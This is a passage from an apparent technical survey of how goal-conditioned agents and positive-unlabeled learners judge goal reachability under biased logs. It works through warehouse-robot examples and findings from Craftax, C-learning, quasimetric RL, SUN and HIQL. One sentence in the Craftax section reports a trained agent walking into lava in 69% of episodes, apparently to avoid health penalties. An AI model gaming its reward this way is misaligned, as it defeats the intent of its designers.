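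| 90/10 log, κ* = 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 90/10 log, true π = 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Log without shelf B, κ* = 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows the estimated probability that each goal is reachable, which is the assumed class prior times Q/F. Shelf B is always reachable, but with κ* the robot treats 78% of the proposals for it as unreachable. It will set out for shelf B only if the loss from a futile trip is less than 0.29 times the gain from a success. Using the true π raises the estimate for shelf B only to 0.30, still below one half, and gives shelf A 1.35, which is impossible for a probability. If the robot has never visited shelf B, its estimates for the shelf and the locked room are both zero, and no choice of π can make them differ.

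For the four coal goals, the lowest ratio is 0.25/0.65, or about 0.38. The agent achieved all four at least occasionally, and if they are possible in every game, the true share is 1.

The two kinds of error can also cancel, leaving κ* close to π even though the probabilities for individual shelves are wrong. In the earlier example where pallets block the aisle on a quarter of the trips, π is 0.45, and a 90/10 log gives a κ* of 0.44. The robot would then give shelf A a probability of 1 and shelf B a probability of 0.22, when the correct probability for both is 0.75.

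The 90/10 log could also arise without bias. The robot may reach 90% of all reachable goals, with shelf B open on only 22% of trips. It would then reach shelf B on about 20% of trips, as before. The log determines only this 20%, which is the propensity times the probability that the shelf is reachable. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that nobody can separate the two factors if any example may have any propensity.

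### If the designer knows the propensities

Bekker and colleagues show how to correct the bias when the propensities are known. Each arrival at a goal with propensity e stands for 1/e reachable proposals, of which 1/e − 1 ended in failure. The 4 arrivals at shelf B therefore stand for 5 proposals each, or 20 in total, and the 36 arrivals at shelf A stand for 40. That makes 60 reachable proposals out of 100, which gives the correct π.

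The method trains a classifier by counting each arrival as 1/e positive examples and 1 − 1/e negative ones, and each failed proposal as one negative example. The weight 1 − 1/e is negative, so it cancels failures at reachable goals. For shelf B it is −4 per arrival, so the 4 arrivals exactly cancel the 16 failed trips. If the propensities e are accurate, the method estimates a classifier's error correctly on average.

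Supplying only the true π amounts to using the average propensity of 2/3 for every goal. The arrivals at shelf B then count as 6 proposals out of 20, and those at shelf A as 54 out of 40, giving the 0.30 and 1.35 in the table.

The resulting error is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true propensity and ê is the one the designer assumes. Shelf B's true propensity is 0.2, so its 4 arrivals represent 20 proposals. If the designer assumes 0.4, the estimate is 10 proposals, which is 10 too few. If the designer assumes 0.1, the estimate is 40, which is 20 too many, so it is safer to guess high.

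A designer might measure propensities on a test course where every goal is reachable, then assume that the robot navigates equally well elsewhere. Low propensities remain expensive even when they are known exactly. Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, prove that the excess error of the corrected classifier shrinks at least as fast as

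√(V/(n · e_min)),

where V is the VC dimension, n the number of proposals and e_min the lowest propensity. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the lowest propensity falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the robot needs ten times as many proposals. At zero the bound no longer applies, because there are no arrivals to reweight.

Coudray and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Cannings and others on when no correction is needed. A classifier that treats every failure as an impossible goal still ends up making the right decisions if every goal with η above 1/2 has a propensity of at least 1/(2η), where η is the probability that the goal is reachable. For goals that are always reachable, the threshold is one half. Shelf A meets this condition, but shelf B doesn't.

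### Assuming a simpler pattern of bias

If the propensities are unknown, Bekker and colleagues suggest assuming that they depend on only a few attributes. Suppose the robot's propensity depends only on distance, and the locked room is as far from the dock as shelf B. The designer can divide the goals into a near group and a far group, and SCAR holds within each. All 4 arrivals in the far group are at shelf B, which accounts for a third of that group's 60 proposals, so κ* for the group is 1/3. For the near group it is 1. This gives 20 reachable proposals in the far group and 40 in the near group, which add up to the correct total of 60.

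This works because the arrivals at shelf B show how often the robot succeeds at that distance. At the same success rate, it should have reached the locked room on about 8 of 40 trips if the room were reachable, but it never did. If a narrow passage made the room harder to reach than the shelf, the room could look unreachable even if it weren't. Each group also needs some arrivals and at least one kind of goal that is sure to be reachable. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, and many would have no arrivals.

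To avoid splitting the data, Bekker and colleagues fit a classifier and a propensity model together. They start with a classifier that treats unlabeled examples as negative, then alternate between estimating how likely each failed proposal was to be reachable and refitting both models with those estimates. For a goal with a 50% chance of being reachable, one failure lowers the estimate to 44% if the propensity is 0.2 and to 9% if it is 0.9. The propensity model must be simpler than the classifier, because otherwise changes in one model can compensate for changes in the other.

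Another approach, which Coudray and colleagues attribute to a 2018 paper by He and others, assumes that the propensity rises with the probability of being positive. Success rates then rank goals correctly, though they don't show where to put the cut-off. This assumption is doubtful for robots. Shelf B, which is always reachable, might have a success rate of 20%, while a storeroom beside the dock might have a rate of 45% despite being open only half the time. The ranking would wrongly put the storeroom first.

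### Testing for bias

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a statistical test of SCAR. It takes π as given and has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, and rank the unlabeled ones by score.
2. Add the highest-ranked ones to the labeled examples until the set contains a share π of all the data. This is the presumed set of positives.
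3. Draw random labels from that set many times, with the same probability for each member, and measure how much each draw differs from the whole set.
4. Reject SCAR if the real labels differ from the set more than nearly all of the random draws do.

With 100 warehouse proposals and π = 0.6, the presumed set consists of the 40 arrivals and the 20 highest-scoring failures. Four of these failures are for shelf A and 16 are for shelf B, so the set has 40 trips to shelf A and 20 to shelf B. A random draw of 40 trips from this set would contain about 27 to shelf A and 13 to shelf B. The real log has 36 and 4, so the test rejects SCAR.

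But if the robot uses its own estimate of 0.44 for π, the presumed set includes only 4 failures, all at shelf A, so 91% of the set is from shelf A. The log's 90% nearly matches this, so the test detects no bias. To detect the bias, the robot needs a value of π from outside its biased log. Teisseyre and colleagues note that estimating π under such bias requires assumptions of its own. They also found that setting π too high often produces false alarms, because negatives enter the presumed set.

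They tried several ways of measuring the difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of each feature separately. On seven real datasets, its false alarm rate stayed within the 5% target, but its power varied widely. In one series, the propensity rose from 27% to 73% as a single feature went from −1 to 1, and the test detected this in 24% of trials on breast cancer records and in all trials on banknote data. With a stronger bias, from 12% to 88%, detection rates ranged from 57% to 100%. In another series, the labeling favored the most obvious positives, which resembles a robot's bias toward easy goals. On one dataset in that series, the test detected the weaker bias in only 6% of trials and the stronger one in 30%.

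A failure to reject SCAR is therefore weak evidence that it holds. But correcting for bias that isn't there can lower accuracy and slow training. Teisseyre and colleagues compared two methods on photographs with a constant propensity, and the one that assumed SCAR classified 81% correctly. The one that allowed for bias classified 72% correctly and took nearly five times as long to train.

### How much data a biased log requires

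The rule that accepts every reached goal and as few other proposals as possible is less sensitive to bias, because it does not depend on how often the robot reached each goal. After the robot has been to shelf B once, the rule selects the two shelves, whether the log is split 90/10 or 67/33.

The bias does affect how long the robot has to wait for that first visit. The wait depends on r, the ratio by which Mansouri and Ben-David limit how underrepresented a goal may be in the log. Shelf B sets it here, at 0.1/0.33 = 0.3. For VC dimension d, error ε and confidence 1 − δ, they show that it is enough for the number of reached goals to grow as

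(d·ln(1/(rε)) + ln(1/δ))/(rε),

while the number of proposals needed is the same as without bias. They also prove that every learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/(rε) reached goals in the worst case, so a better algorithm can't remove the factor 1/r. At r = 0.3 the robot needs about 3.3 times as many arrivals as with an unbiased log. If only 1% of its arrivals were at shelf B, it would need about 33 times as many.

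These bounds assume that the robot reaches only goals that someone might propose. Hindsight relabeling breaks this assumption by adding places where the robot stopped, such as the corridor, as reached goals. Mansouri and Ben-David call the more general case positive covariate shift, and it can make learning enormously harder. A hypothesis may be right about every proposed goal and still reject the corridor, so a learner that keeps only hypotheses accepting every reached goal could discard the correct one. It first has to find out which reached goals resemble proposed ones.

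They construct a case with VC dimension 1, r = ½ and at least half of the proposals reachable, in which the number of examples needed must grow with the square root of the number of possible goals. The 15-puzzle has about 1.3 trillion arrangements with the blank in its corner. With that many goals, a learner would need about 590,000 examples to get its error below 10% with 90% confidence. Without the extra goals, the number of examples needed would not depend on the number of goals.

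For goals described by k continuous features, the bound grows exponentially with k, even if there is a gap between reachable and unreachable proposals. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the gap is at least 0.11. In the worst case, the same accuracy then requires about 52,000 examples for 10 features and 5.2 billion for 20.

Mansouri and Ben-David also give an algorithm for this case. It divides the space into small boxes, discards reached goals in any box that contains no proposal, and then accepts as few proposals as possible. The number of reached goals it needs grows only with 1/r², but the number of proposals it needs grows with the number of boxes. With a margin of 0.1 around each proposal, three features give about 5,200 boxes and ten give about a quadrillion. A sampler can generate proposals without moving the robot, but not a quadrillion of them. This is another reason to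 leave out relabeled goals that nobody would propose.

All of these guarantees require one hypothesis to be exactly right. If none is, the learner may have to choose a hypothesis that rejects some arrivals, so its choice again depends on how frequent those arrivals are. With an unbiased log and a known π, it can get within ε of the best hypothesis's error, but both samples must grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Without π, the best possible guarantee is the factor given earlier, which is 1.5 in the warehouse.

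The learner that comes close to this factor adds the share of proposals each hypothesis accepts to the share of reached goals it rejects, and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total.

| Hypothesis | Sum with an unbiased log | Sum with a 90/10 log |
|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accept shelf A | 0.73 | **0.50** |
| Accept both shelves | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

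With the 90/10 log, the learner refuses shelf B because the few arrivals there no longer justify accepting 20% more of the proposals. Even if the learner is given π, which changes the weight on the second share to 2π = 1.2, accepting shelf A alone still gives the lowest sum, 0.52.

Mansouri and Ben-David do prove a bound for arbitrarily biased logs. It adds a penalty based on the largest difference between Q and P over sets on which hypotheses disagree. In the warehouse, that difference is 0.23. Even with unlimited data and a known π, the bound on the error rate is 112%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

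### Goals that no agent reached in Craftax

A large log can be missing many goals. In their 2026 Craftax study, Matthews and colleagues report that many goals were never achieved in their comparison of algorithms, especially in the full game. Averaged over five runs of a billion steps, Dual LEO's success rate is 0.00 for 28 of the 136 goals in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with one floor. Rounding could hide an occasional success, and other evidence shows more clearly that several of these goals are possible.

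| Goals with a success rate of 0.00 | Number | Evidence that they are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Have an iron pickaxe or an iron sword | 2 | another agent makes both |
| Hold one piece of iron or one diamond | 2 | another agent collects both |
| Stand next to a ripe plant, on a given side | 4 | another agent sometimes eats ripe plants |
| Hold 6 to 9 pieces of coal | 4 | indirect: Dual LEO held 5 in 41% of attempts |
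| Hold 2 to 9 pieces of iron | 8 | indirect: iron is fairly common on the map |
| Hold 2 to 9 diamonds | 8 | depends on the map |

The other agent, from *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026), trained for 10 billion steps with PPO, a standard algorithm. It was rewarded for the game's achievements instead of being given goals. It obtained nearly every achievement in each episode and collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 episodes. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so the iron goals are possible too.

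Even this agent's record depended on its rewards. It ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, apparently to avoid the penalties for losing health. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for death, the agent stopped and became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants.

Dual LEO came close to getting iron. It reached the goal of standing next to iron in about 95% of attempts, and the goal of making a stone pickaxe, the tool needed to mine iron, in 91%. But its success rate at the goal of holding a piece of iron was 0.00, the same as for an impossible goal.

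Suppose a user proposes all 136 goals equally often and the robot's log consists of Dual LEO's successes. The easiest goals succeed every time, so κ* equals the average success rate, 0.75. But Dual LEO achieved 108 of the goals, or 79%. Adding the first three rows of the table raises the share to 85%.

Whether a diamond goal is reachable may change from one game to the next. According to *SCALAR* (2026), a method for learning and combining skills, every Classic map has at least one diamond, and diamonds make up 0.5% of stone tiles. A player can't hold nine diamonds on a map that has eight, so that goal is reachable on some maps and not on others. A description that leaves out the map therefore also breaks the assumption of separate supports.

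In the full game, Dual LEO reached the first dungeon floor in 20% of attempts and had a success rate of 0.00 for every deeper floor. A player must kill eight orcs to reach the second dungeon floor. *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a paper on a method that generates new skills for agents, reports that trained algorithms have reached the first four levels, counting the surface, but none below. A person can reach the deeper levels, since one of the original Craftax paper's authors completed every achievement in a single run after about five hours of play.

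The goal of standing next to the edge of the world is harder to judge. Dual LEO reached it in about 80% of attempts in Classic, but its success rate in the full game was 0.00. The full game's surface map is smaller, so the edge should be closer, which suggests that something in the full game prevents the agent from standing next to it. But the success rate would also be 0.00 if the agent had never gone to the edge.

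## What goal-conditioned value functions learn about unreachable goals

An agent's transitions, unlike its success rate, can show whether something blocks it at the edge of the Craftax world if it walked up to the edge and tried every move there. An agent that never went near the edge has no transitions from that part of the map.

Positive-unlabeled learning treats each goal as a separate example, so it doesn't use the evidence from transitions, which link goals together. A robot that has gone from the dock to the corridor on one run, and from the corridor to a storeroom on another, has shown that it can get from the dock to the storeroom, even if it has never made the whole trip.

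### A proof from nine transitions

A smaller example warehouse has a dock, a corridor, a storeroom and a locked room. The storeroom door opens only from the corridor. The robot has three actions, and each always has the same result in a given place.

| Place | Forward | Back | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | corridor | dock | dock |
| Corridor | storeroom | dock | corridor (locked door) |
| Storeroom | storeroom | storeroom (one-way door) | storeroom |

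The closure of the observed transitions is the set of places the robot can get to by following transitions in its log. For a robot starting at the dock, the closure consists of the dock, the corridor and the storeroom. Everything in the closure is reachable, because the robot can repeat the transitions that lead there.

If the robot has also tried every action in every place in the closure, every place outside it is unreachable. The robot starts inside the closure, and any action it takes there repeats a transition from the log, which leads to another place inside, so the robot can never leave.

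This proves that the robot can't reach the locked room. The proof needs no goal labeled "impossible", no class prior and no propensities, and it doesn't depend on how often the robot made each transition. The closure from the storeroom contains only the storeroom itself, so three transitions prove that a robot there can't return to its dock.

The robot has to try all the actions at the dock and in the corridor before it gets stuck in the storeroom, unless someone carries it back for another episode. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Tarbouriech and others that learning to reach many goals can be exponentially harder without such resets. The proof also assumes that the state description is complete. If staff unlock the room at night and the robot doesn't record the time, nine daytime transitions can't prove what is unreachable at night.

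### One untried action

Suppose the robot has never turned left in the corridor. The other eight transitions would be the same whether the door is locked or open, so we can't tell from the log whether the room is reachable. If a whole wing of the building lies behind that door, this one missing transition leaves us unable to tell whether any goal in the wing is reachable. The proof about the storeroom still holds, because the robot has tried every action there.

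Yang and colleagues analyze an agent that accepts a goal only if observed transitions lead to it. They prove that it never accepts an unreachable goal, even when actions have random outcomes, because any transition that has been observed has a probability above zero. But the agent may reject reachable goals forever. Before its first step, it accepts only its starting state as a goal, so it would choose that state in every episode and never move.

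A few random actions at the start may not be enough. In their example, one action leads to the goal and the other leaves the agent where it is. If the random actions are all the second kind, the agent never discovers the goal.

An optimistic agent makes the opposite mistake. AdaGoal, the method that Tarbouriech and others proposed in 2022, initially treats every goal as near enough to try and discards goals as evidence accumulates. It doesn't exclude goals within its chosen distance, but it may waste attempts on impossible ones. Yang and colleagues estimate that without the filter, their own agent would select an unreachable goal about

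ln(SAT/δ)/ε²

times before its uncertainty about the goal fell to ε, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps and δ the permitted chance of error. With 100 states, 4 actions, 100,000 steps, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,050 attempts at each impossible goal.

### Chance outcomes

When an action can have several results, one try doesn't reveal them all. If the latch on the locked room slips open once in 10,000 pushes, the robot needs about 30,000 pushes for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. To be 95% confident that it hasn't missed a result this rare in any of the nine combinations of place and action, the robot must try each one about 52,000 times.

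Even then, the robot has ruled out only results at least that likely. If the chance of an unseen result is at most p at each step, a trip of h steps leaves the closure with probability at most h·p. For p = 1/10,000 and a limit of 30 steps, that is 0.3%. That bound is good enough for deciding whether to attempt a goal, but it doesn't prove that the goal is strictly unreachable.

Listing every transition is also impractical in most worlds. The 15-puzzle has about 10.5 trillion reachable states, counting every position of the blank, and about 31 trillion moves between them. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. Agents therefore use neural networks to generalize from the transitions they have seen.

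### The closure as a set of values

A goal-conditioned value function can represent the closure numerically. Yang and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and multiply the reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step the agent takes. The value of goal g from state s is the average of γ^T(g), where T(g) is the first hitting time. A goal that the agent is certain to reach in d steps has value γ^d. Yang and colleagues prove that a goal has value exactly zero if no policy available to the agent can reach it.

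The agent doesn't have to wait forever to learn this, because it can compute each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. In a world without chance, the best value of a goal from s is γ times the highest value among the states that one action leads to. Let M be the highest value of the locked room as a goal from the dock, the corridor or the storeroom. As in the closure argument, every action in these places leads to one of them, so M can be at most γM. Since γ is below 1 and values can't be negative, M must be zero.

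With the reward of −1 per step that Andrychowicz and colleagues use, the value of a goal d steps away is instead

−(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ),

if the last step counts too. With γ = 0.99, the two versions compare as follows.

| Steps to the goal | Value with −1 per step | Value with 1 on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | −63.4 | 0.37 |
| 300 | −95.1 | 0.049 |
| 500 | −99.3 | 0.0066 |
| Unreachable | −100 | 0 |

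With an error of one point on the scale from 0 to −100, the robot can't distinguish an unreachable goal from a goal more than about 460 steps away.

Stopping training early can also give reachable and unreachable goals the same value. If all values start at 0 and each step gives a reward of −1, then after k rounds of updates an unreachable goal has the same value as a goal k steps away. After 100 rounds, the locked room seems to be 100 steps from the dock. If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 on arrival and all values start at 0, the locked room has the right value from the beginning, but every reachable goal whose reward hasn't yet spread back to the dock also has a value of 0.

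A discount factor closer to 1 widens the gap in value between distant and unreachable goals. With γ = 0.999, a goal 500 steps away has a value of −394 and an unreachable one −1,000. However, the unreachable goal's value takes about 4,600 rounds of updates to come within 1% of −1,000, and a goal 5,000 steps away still has a value of −993.

Values also combine distance with luck. Suppose a ten-step route to a shelf includes the ramp that drops the robot into a pit half the time. The shelf's value is 0.45, the same as that of a shelf 79 steps away that the robot is certain to reach. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a goal is impossible, but an exact value above zero proves that it is possible. Yang and colleagues give a bound for the chance of arriving within n steps:

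Pr(T(g) ≤ n) ≥ V(s, g) − γ^(n+1).

For a value of 0.366, this guarantees at least an 18% chance of arriving within 168 steps.

### Which goals serve as negatives

The equations apply to every state-goal pair, but a network learns only from the pairs in its training data. Suppose the robot's log contains one run from the dock to the corridor and another from the corridor to the storeroom. The table shows what three ways of choosing goals imply for two pairs that never occur within a single run.

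| Goals in training | Storeroom from the dock (possible) | Dock from the storeroom (impossible) |
|---|---|---|
| Later states from the same run | no examples | no examples |
| Also random states, as failures | pushed toward 0 | pushed toward 0 |
| Also random states, with values computed from the next state | 0.98 | 0 |

When all the training goals are later states from the same run, a network can fit the data well by giving every state-goal pair a high value. Any low value for an impossible goal therefore has to come from how the network happens to generalize.

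Counting random goals as failures supplies the missing negative examples, but it assumes that the robot could not have gone on to reach those goals. The assumption is correct when the robot is in the storeroom and the goal is the dock, but the robot can reach the storeroom from the dock, so counting that goal as a failure mislabels it.

Computing the value from the next state avoids that assumption. The network learns that the storeroom is one step from the corridor, and the corridor one step from the dock, so the storeroom's value from the dock becomes 0.99² ≈ 0.98. The dock's only consistent value from the storeroom is zero, if the robot has tried every action in the storeroom. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, describe one such standard recipe. It takes some goals from later states in the same trajectory and samples the rest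 uniformly from the whole dataset. The random goals are called "negative", although many of them may be reachable and their values can rise during training.

Bagatella and Martius tested such methods on 200,000 transitions from unsupervised exploration, about two hours of activity per environment. The learned values had false local peaks, where an agent that follows rising values can get stuck before it reaches the goal. These failures look like failures at an impossible goal. Planning a few steps ahead with a learned model of the world often helped.

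Untried actions cause a more basic problem, because the value of a state depends on the highest value among all its actions, including those nobody has tried. If the network assigns 0.5 to turning left toward the locked room, the value of reaching the room becomes 0.5 from the corridor and 0.495 from the dock, though nothing in the log supports this. A robot that can still explore will turn left, hit the door and correct the estimate, but one that learns from a fixed log cannot.

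### Treating untried actions as failures

*Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues) trained robot arms on a fixed log of more than 800,000 episodes, collected over six months of continuous operation on seven robots. It assumes that a robot that departs from the logged actions will not reach the goal, unless some trajectory shows it recovering. Training therefore pushes the values of untried actions toward zero. It samples these actions in proportion to the exponential of their current values, so it corrects the most overrated ones most often.

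In the small warehouse, this method gives turning left a value of zero, so it classifies the locked room as unreachable. It would do the same if the door were open. Like the filter that Yang and colleagues analyze, it treats a transition missing from the data as impossible, so it is more likely to reject a possible goal than to accept an impossible one.

Chebotar and colleagues compared several kinds of negative examples on four simulated tasks. With relabeled successes alone, the robot learned none of the tasks. With random goals as negatives, it learned only the easiest, picking up a block and putting it somewhere else. They suggest that random goals are often too easy to reject, because a goal drawn from a large log may show an entirely different scene. An agent that is still collecting data gets harder negatives from its own failed attempts at particular goals.

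Training only on relabeled successes gave a 0% success rate on real robots. *Actionable Models* succeeded in 92% of trials at grasping a specified object, 74% at rearranging objects and 66% at placing an object in a container. Without goal chaining, the success rate at the container task fell from 66% to 8%. Goal chaining also trains on each trajectory with random goals from the log. If the trajectory does not end at the goal, the method uses the network's current value for that goal at the trajectory's final state, so value from a success in one run can spread to earlier steps in another.

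In these trials, the researchers made each goal image by arranging the objects in the same scene, so the goals were all possible. The results show that the negatives helped robots reach such goals, but the trials didn't test how well the values would identify impossible ones.

### Classifying future states

Two unrelated methods share the name C-learning. *C-Learning* by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine trains a classifier to tell states that followed a given state and action from random states in the log. Let p₊(g | s, a) be the distribution of later states under the policy, with near ones weighted more heavily, and p(g) the overall distribution of later states. The ideal score is

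p₊(g | s, a)/(p₊(g | s, a) + p(g)).

Dividing the score by one minus the score gives the ratio p₊/p. Suppose shelf B makes up 2% of all later states, 6% of those after a right turn at the junction, and none of those after a left turn. The score for shelf B is then 0.75 after a right turn, giving a ratio of 3, and 0 after a left turn.

The formula has the same form as P/(P + F), the score from positive-unlabeled learning. The robot doesn't need the class prior, though, because it is estimating how often it will be in a certain place, not which members of a mixture belong to a hidden class. Multiplying the ratio of 3 by the overall share of 2% gives the answer, 6%.

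However, the ratio describes only one policy. If the robot always turns right, a shelf on the left has a ratio of zero, just like the locked room. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues) shows that a simpler version of the method learns the logarithm of this ratio for the average of the policies that produced the logged data. If the robot pursued shelf B on one trip in ten and always arrived, the ratio would reflect arrival on one trip in ten, rather than on every trip where it pursued shelf B.

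*C-Learning* can use the recorded transitions to estimate the ratio for a different policy, because the ratios obey an equation like the one for values:

ratio(s, a, g) = (1 − γ)·Pr(next state is g)/p(g) + γ · average ratio(s′, a′, g),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the new policy takes there. The method can then improve the policy and estimate the ratios again. For finite worlds, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that the goal-reaching version converges to the best policy. If the data cover every action, a ratio of zero then means that no policy reaches the goal.

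This applies only to goals that appear somewhere in the log. The locked room never appears in the classifier's training data, either as a later state or as a random one, so p₊ and p are both zero and the ratio is undefined. Any score the classifier gives the room is extrapolated from similar-looking places.

The same researchers compared this method with ordinary value learning and, from that, predicted what share of goals should be random. If the other goals are the next state in the trajectory, the predicted best share is (1 + γ)/2, or 99.5% for γ = 0.99. This was close to the best share in their tests. When the share was far too high or too low, the learned values predicted future states worse than a uniform distribution did.

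### Adding a time limit

The other method, *C-Learning* by Naderian and colleagues, estimates the probability C(s, a, g, h) of reaching goal g within h steps. If the goal doesn't already hold, C is the average, over the possible next states, of the highest probability of reaching it within h − 1 steps. When no steps are left, C is 1 if the goal holds and 0 otherwise.

If a goal is exactly 500 steps away in a deterministic world, C is 0 for a limit of 499 steps and 1 for a limit of 500. For an unreachable goal, C is 0 at every limit. At a limit of 500, the two goals therefore differ by the full range of C, whereas with a discount factor of 0.99 their values differ by less than 1% of the range. In a world with N states, any reachable goal can be reached within N − 1 steps, so if C is exactly zero for every action at that limit, the goal is unreachable.

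Naderian and colleagues make a similar argument about choosing actions. Suppose the best action leads to a goal in 5 steps and a worse one in 7. Their discounted values are 0.951 and 0.932, so an error of about 0.01 in each could reverse their order. The probabilities of reaching the goal within 5 steps are 1 and 0, so errors of that size would not reverse the order.

This method gets its negative examples from the time limit. In deterministic environments, training pairs each state with goals reached later in the same episode and chooses the time limit separately. A goal that the robot reached 20 steps later may therefore appear with a limit of 7 steps, which teaches the network that the goal can't be reached in time, unless there is a shortcut. But if the robot never reached a goal later in an episode after visiting a state, training never pairs the two, so the network still depends on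 generalization for goals that are unreachable at any time limit.

Naderian and colleagues illustrated the learned probabilities with a simulated car that could turn by at most 5 degrees per step. The car can quickly reach places ahead of and behind it, but not those beside it. The network learned this dumbbell-shaped region, which grew as the step limit rose from 7 to 15 to 25. They removed the walls for this test, so it mainly shows that the network can recognize goals that take too many steps to reach.

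### Pushing states apart

Another approach is to learn a distance from each state to each goal. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, which is wrong for a one-way door. A quasimetric drops this requirement but keeps the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

so a direct trip is never longer than one through an intermediate point w. Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, use a network whose structure guarantees this inequality even before training.

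Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which Wang and others introduced in 2023, keeps the distance across each observed transition at no more than one step and pushes other pairs of states as far apart as the triangle inequality allows. In the small warehouse, one observed step leads from the dock to the corridor and another from the corridor to the storeroom, so the distance from the dock to the storeroom can be at most 2. Nothing limits the distance from the storeroom back to the dock, because no observed transitions lead that way.

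With exact training, the distance therefore becomes the length of the shortest path in the log, and it grows without limit for any goal outside the closure. Random pairs need no labels, because the logged transitions determine which pairs training can push apart. But the method again treats an untried action as if it led nowhere new. In practice, training also has to stop rewarding extra distance at some point, so unreachable goals and very distant reachable ones can end up with similar distances.

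A value function V can also be converted to a distance by taking −log V. With γ = 0.99, a goal 300 steps away has a distance of 3.02, a goal 500 steps away has a distance of 5.03, and an unreachable goal has an infinite distance. This spreads distant goals out, but it doesn't remove the errors in the values. If the network gives an unreachable goal a value of 0.001 instead of 0, the goal appears to be about 690 steps away.

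### Combining values with novelty

SUN, the exploration method of Yang and colleagues, divides the value of each candidate goal by the number of times the agent has visited it and chooses the goal with the highest result:

score = V(s, g)/n(g).

With exact values, tiles in a room the agent can't enter score zero, however rarely it has visited them.

The guarantee fails if the values contain even small errors, because the score divides each value by n(g), which is small for rarely visited goals. Suppose the network gives a value of 0.01 to an unreachable tile that the agent has visited once, in an earlier episode. That tile scores 0.01, while a nearby tile with a value of 0.9 and 100 visits scores 0.009.

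The network's design can cause such errors. When Yang and colleagues used the same layers to process the agent's position and its goal, the network gave unreachable tiles a value above zero if they looked similar to reachable ones. Using separate layers reduced the problem. When the agent was inside a room with a one-way door and could not leave, the new network assigned almost no value to goals outside, so it had learned the effect of the door.

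SUN also monitors the value while the agent pursues a goal. In a world without chance, each step along the best route divides the exact value by γ, so the value rises. If the value falls below what it was when the agent chose the goal, SUN drops the goal and picks another from a fresh set of candidates. For example, when the robot lands in the pit, the value of a shelf beyond the ramp falls to zero, and the robot stops trying to reach the shelf. The rule misses an impossible goal if the network gives it the same false value everywhere, because the value never falls. A fall also doesn't show that a goal is unreachable, since bad luck or an earlier overestimate can cause it.

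Yang and colleagues compared SUN with random exploration and with two methods that train several networks. AdaGoal, in the version they tested, picks the goal whose value estimates differ most across the networks. DISCOVER adds this difference to the average value. They measured coverage (the share of the space the agent had visited) and how evenly the agent had spread its visits. Scores are averages over training, with a maximum of 1.

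| Method | Coverage, 13 environments | Evenness, 13 environments | Evenness, three isolated rooms | Evenness, four rooms with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.901 | 0.964 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 | 0.920 | 0.952 |
| Random | 0.402 | 0.705 | 0.942 | 0.915 |

The last two columns cover small grids in which the researchers knew exactly which goals were reachable. SUN selected unreachable goals about one eighth as often as a version that used novelty alone, and mainly early in training. AdaGoal kept selecting them throughout training. Its networks give different estimates for an unreachable goal until each has learned from enough failures, and those failed episodes provide little new data.

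Avoiding impossible goals explains only part of SUN's advantage. In the three isolated rooms, random exploration spread its visits almost as evenly as SUN did, without selecting any goals. SUN's lead over random exploration was much larger in tasks that require long, coordinated movements, such as guiding a four-legged robot through a maze. SUN takes its candidate goals from places the agent has already visited, so these tests don't show how it would judge a goal the agent has never reached.

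### Mistaking luck for skill

Chance can also make learned values too high. Bao and colleagues examine HIQL, a 2023 method that learns from a fixed log and chooses waypoints toward a distant goal, preferring those from which the goal has a higher value. They argue that when outcomes depend partly on chance, HIQL gives a waypoint that led to success by luck the same credit as one on a reliable route.

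The bias arises because HIQL learns its values from pairs of successive states, without the actions between them. It gives better outcomes more weight than worse ones to estimate what a good policy could achieve, but without the actions it can't separate the effects of good choices from those of good luck. If better outcomes receive nine times the weight of worse ones, and we ignore the discount, the ramp that works half the time gets a value of 0.9 instead of 0.5. A teleporter that lands next to the goal one time in ten gets 0.5 instead of 0.1.

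This bias makes unlikely goals look likely, but it doesn't by itself give value to an impossible goal, since no lucky outcome leads there. The bias can affect whether a robot attempts a goal. A robot that puts its chance of reaching the shelf at 0.9 will take the ramp unless the loss from falling into the pit is more than nine times the gain from reaching the shelf. At the true value of 0.5, it should refuse if the loss is greater than the gain.

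HIQL can also turn reachable waypoints into an unreachable one, because it represents its choice of waypoint as a single bell curve. Bao and colleagues prove that if half of the successful trajectories go through a corridor on the left and half through one on the right, the center of the best-fitting curve is a weighted average of the two. That average may lie inside the wall between the corridors.

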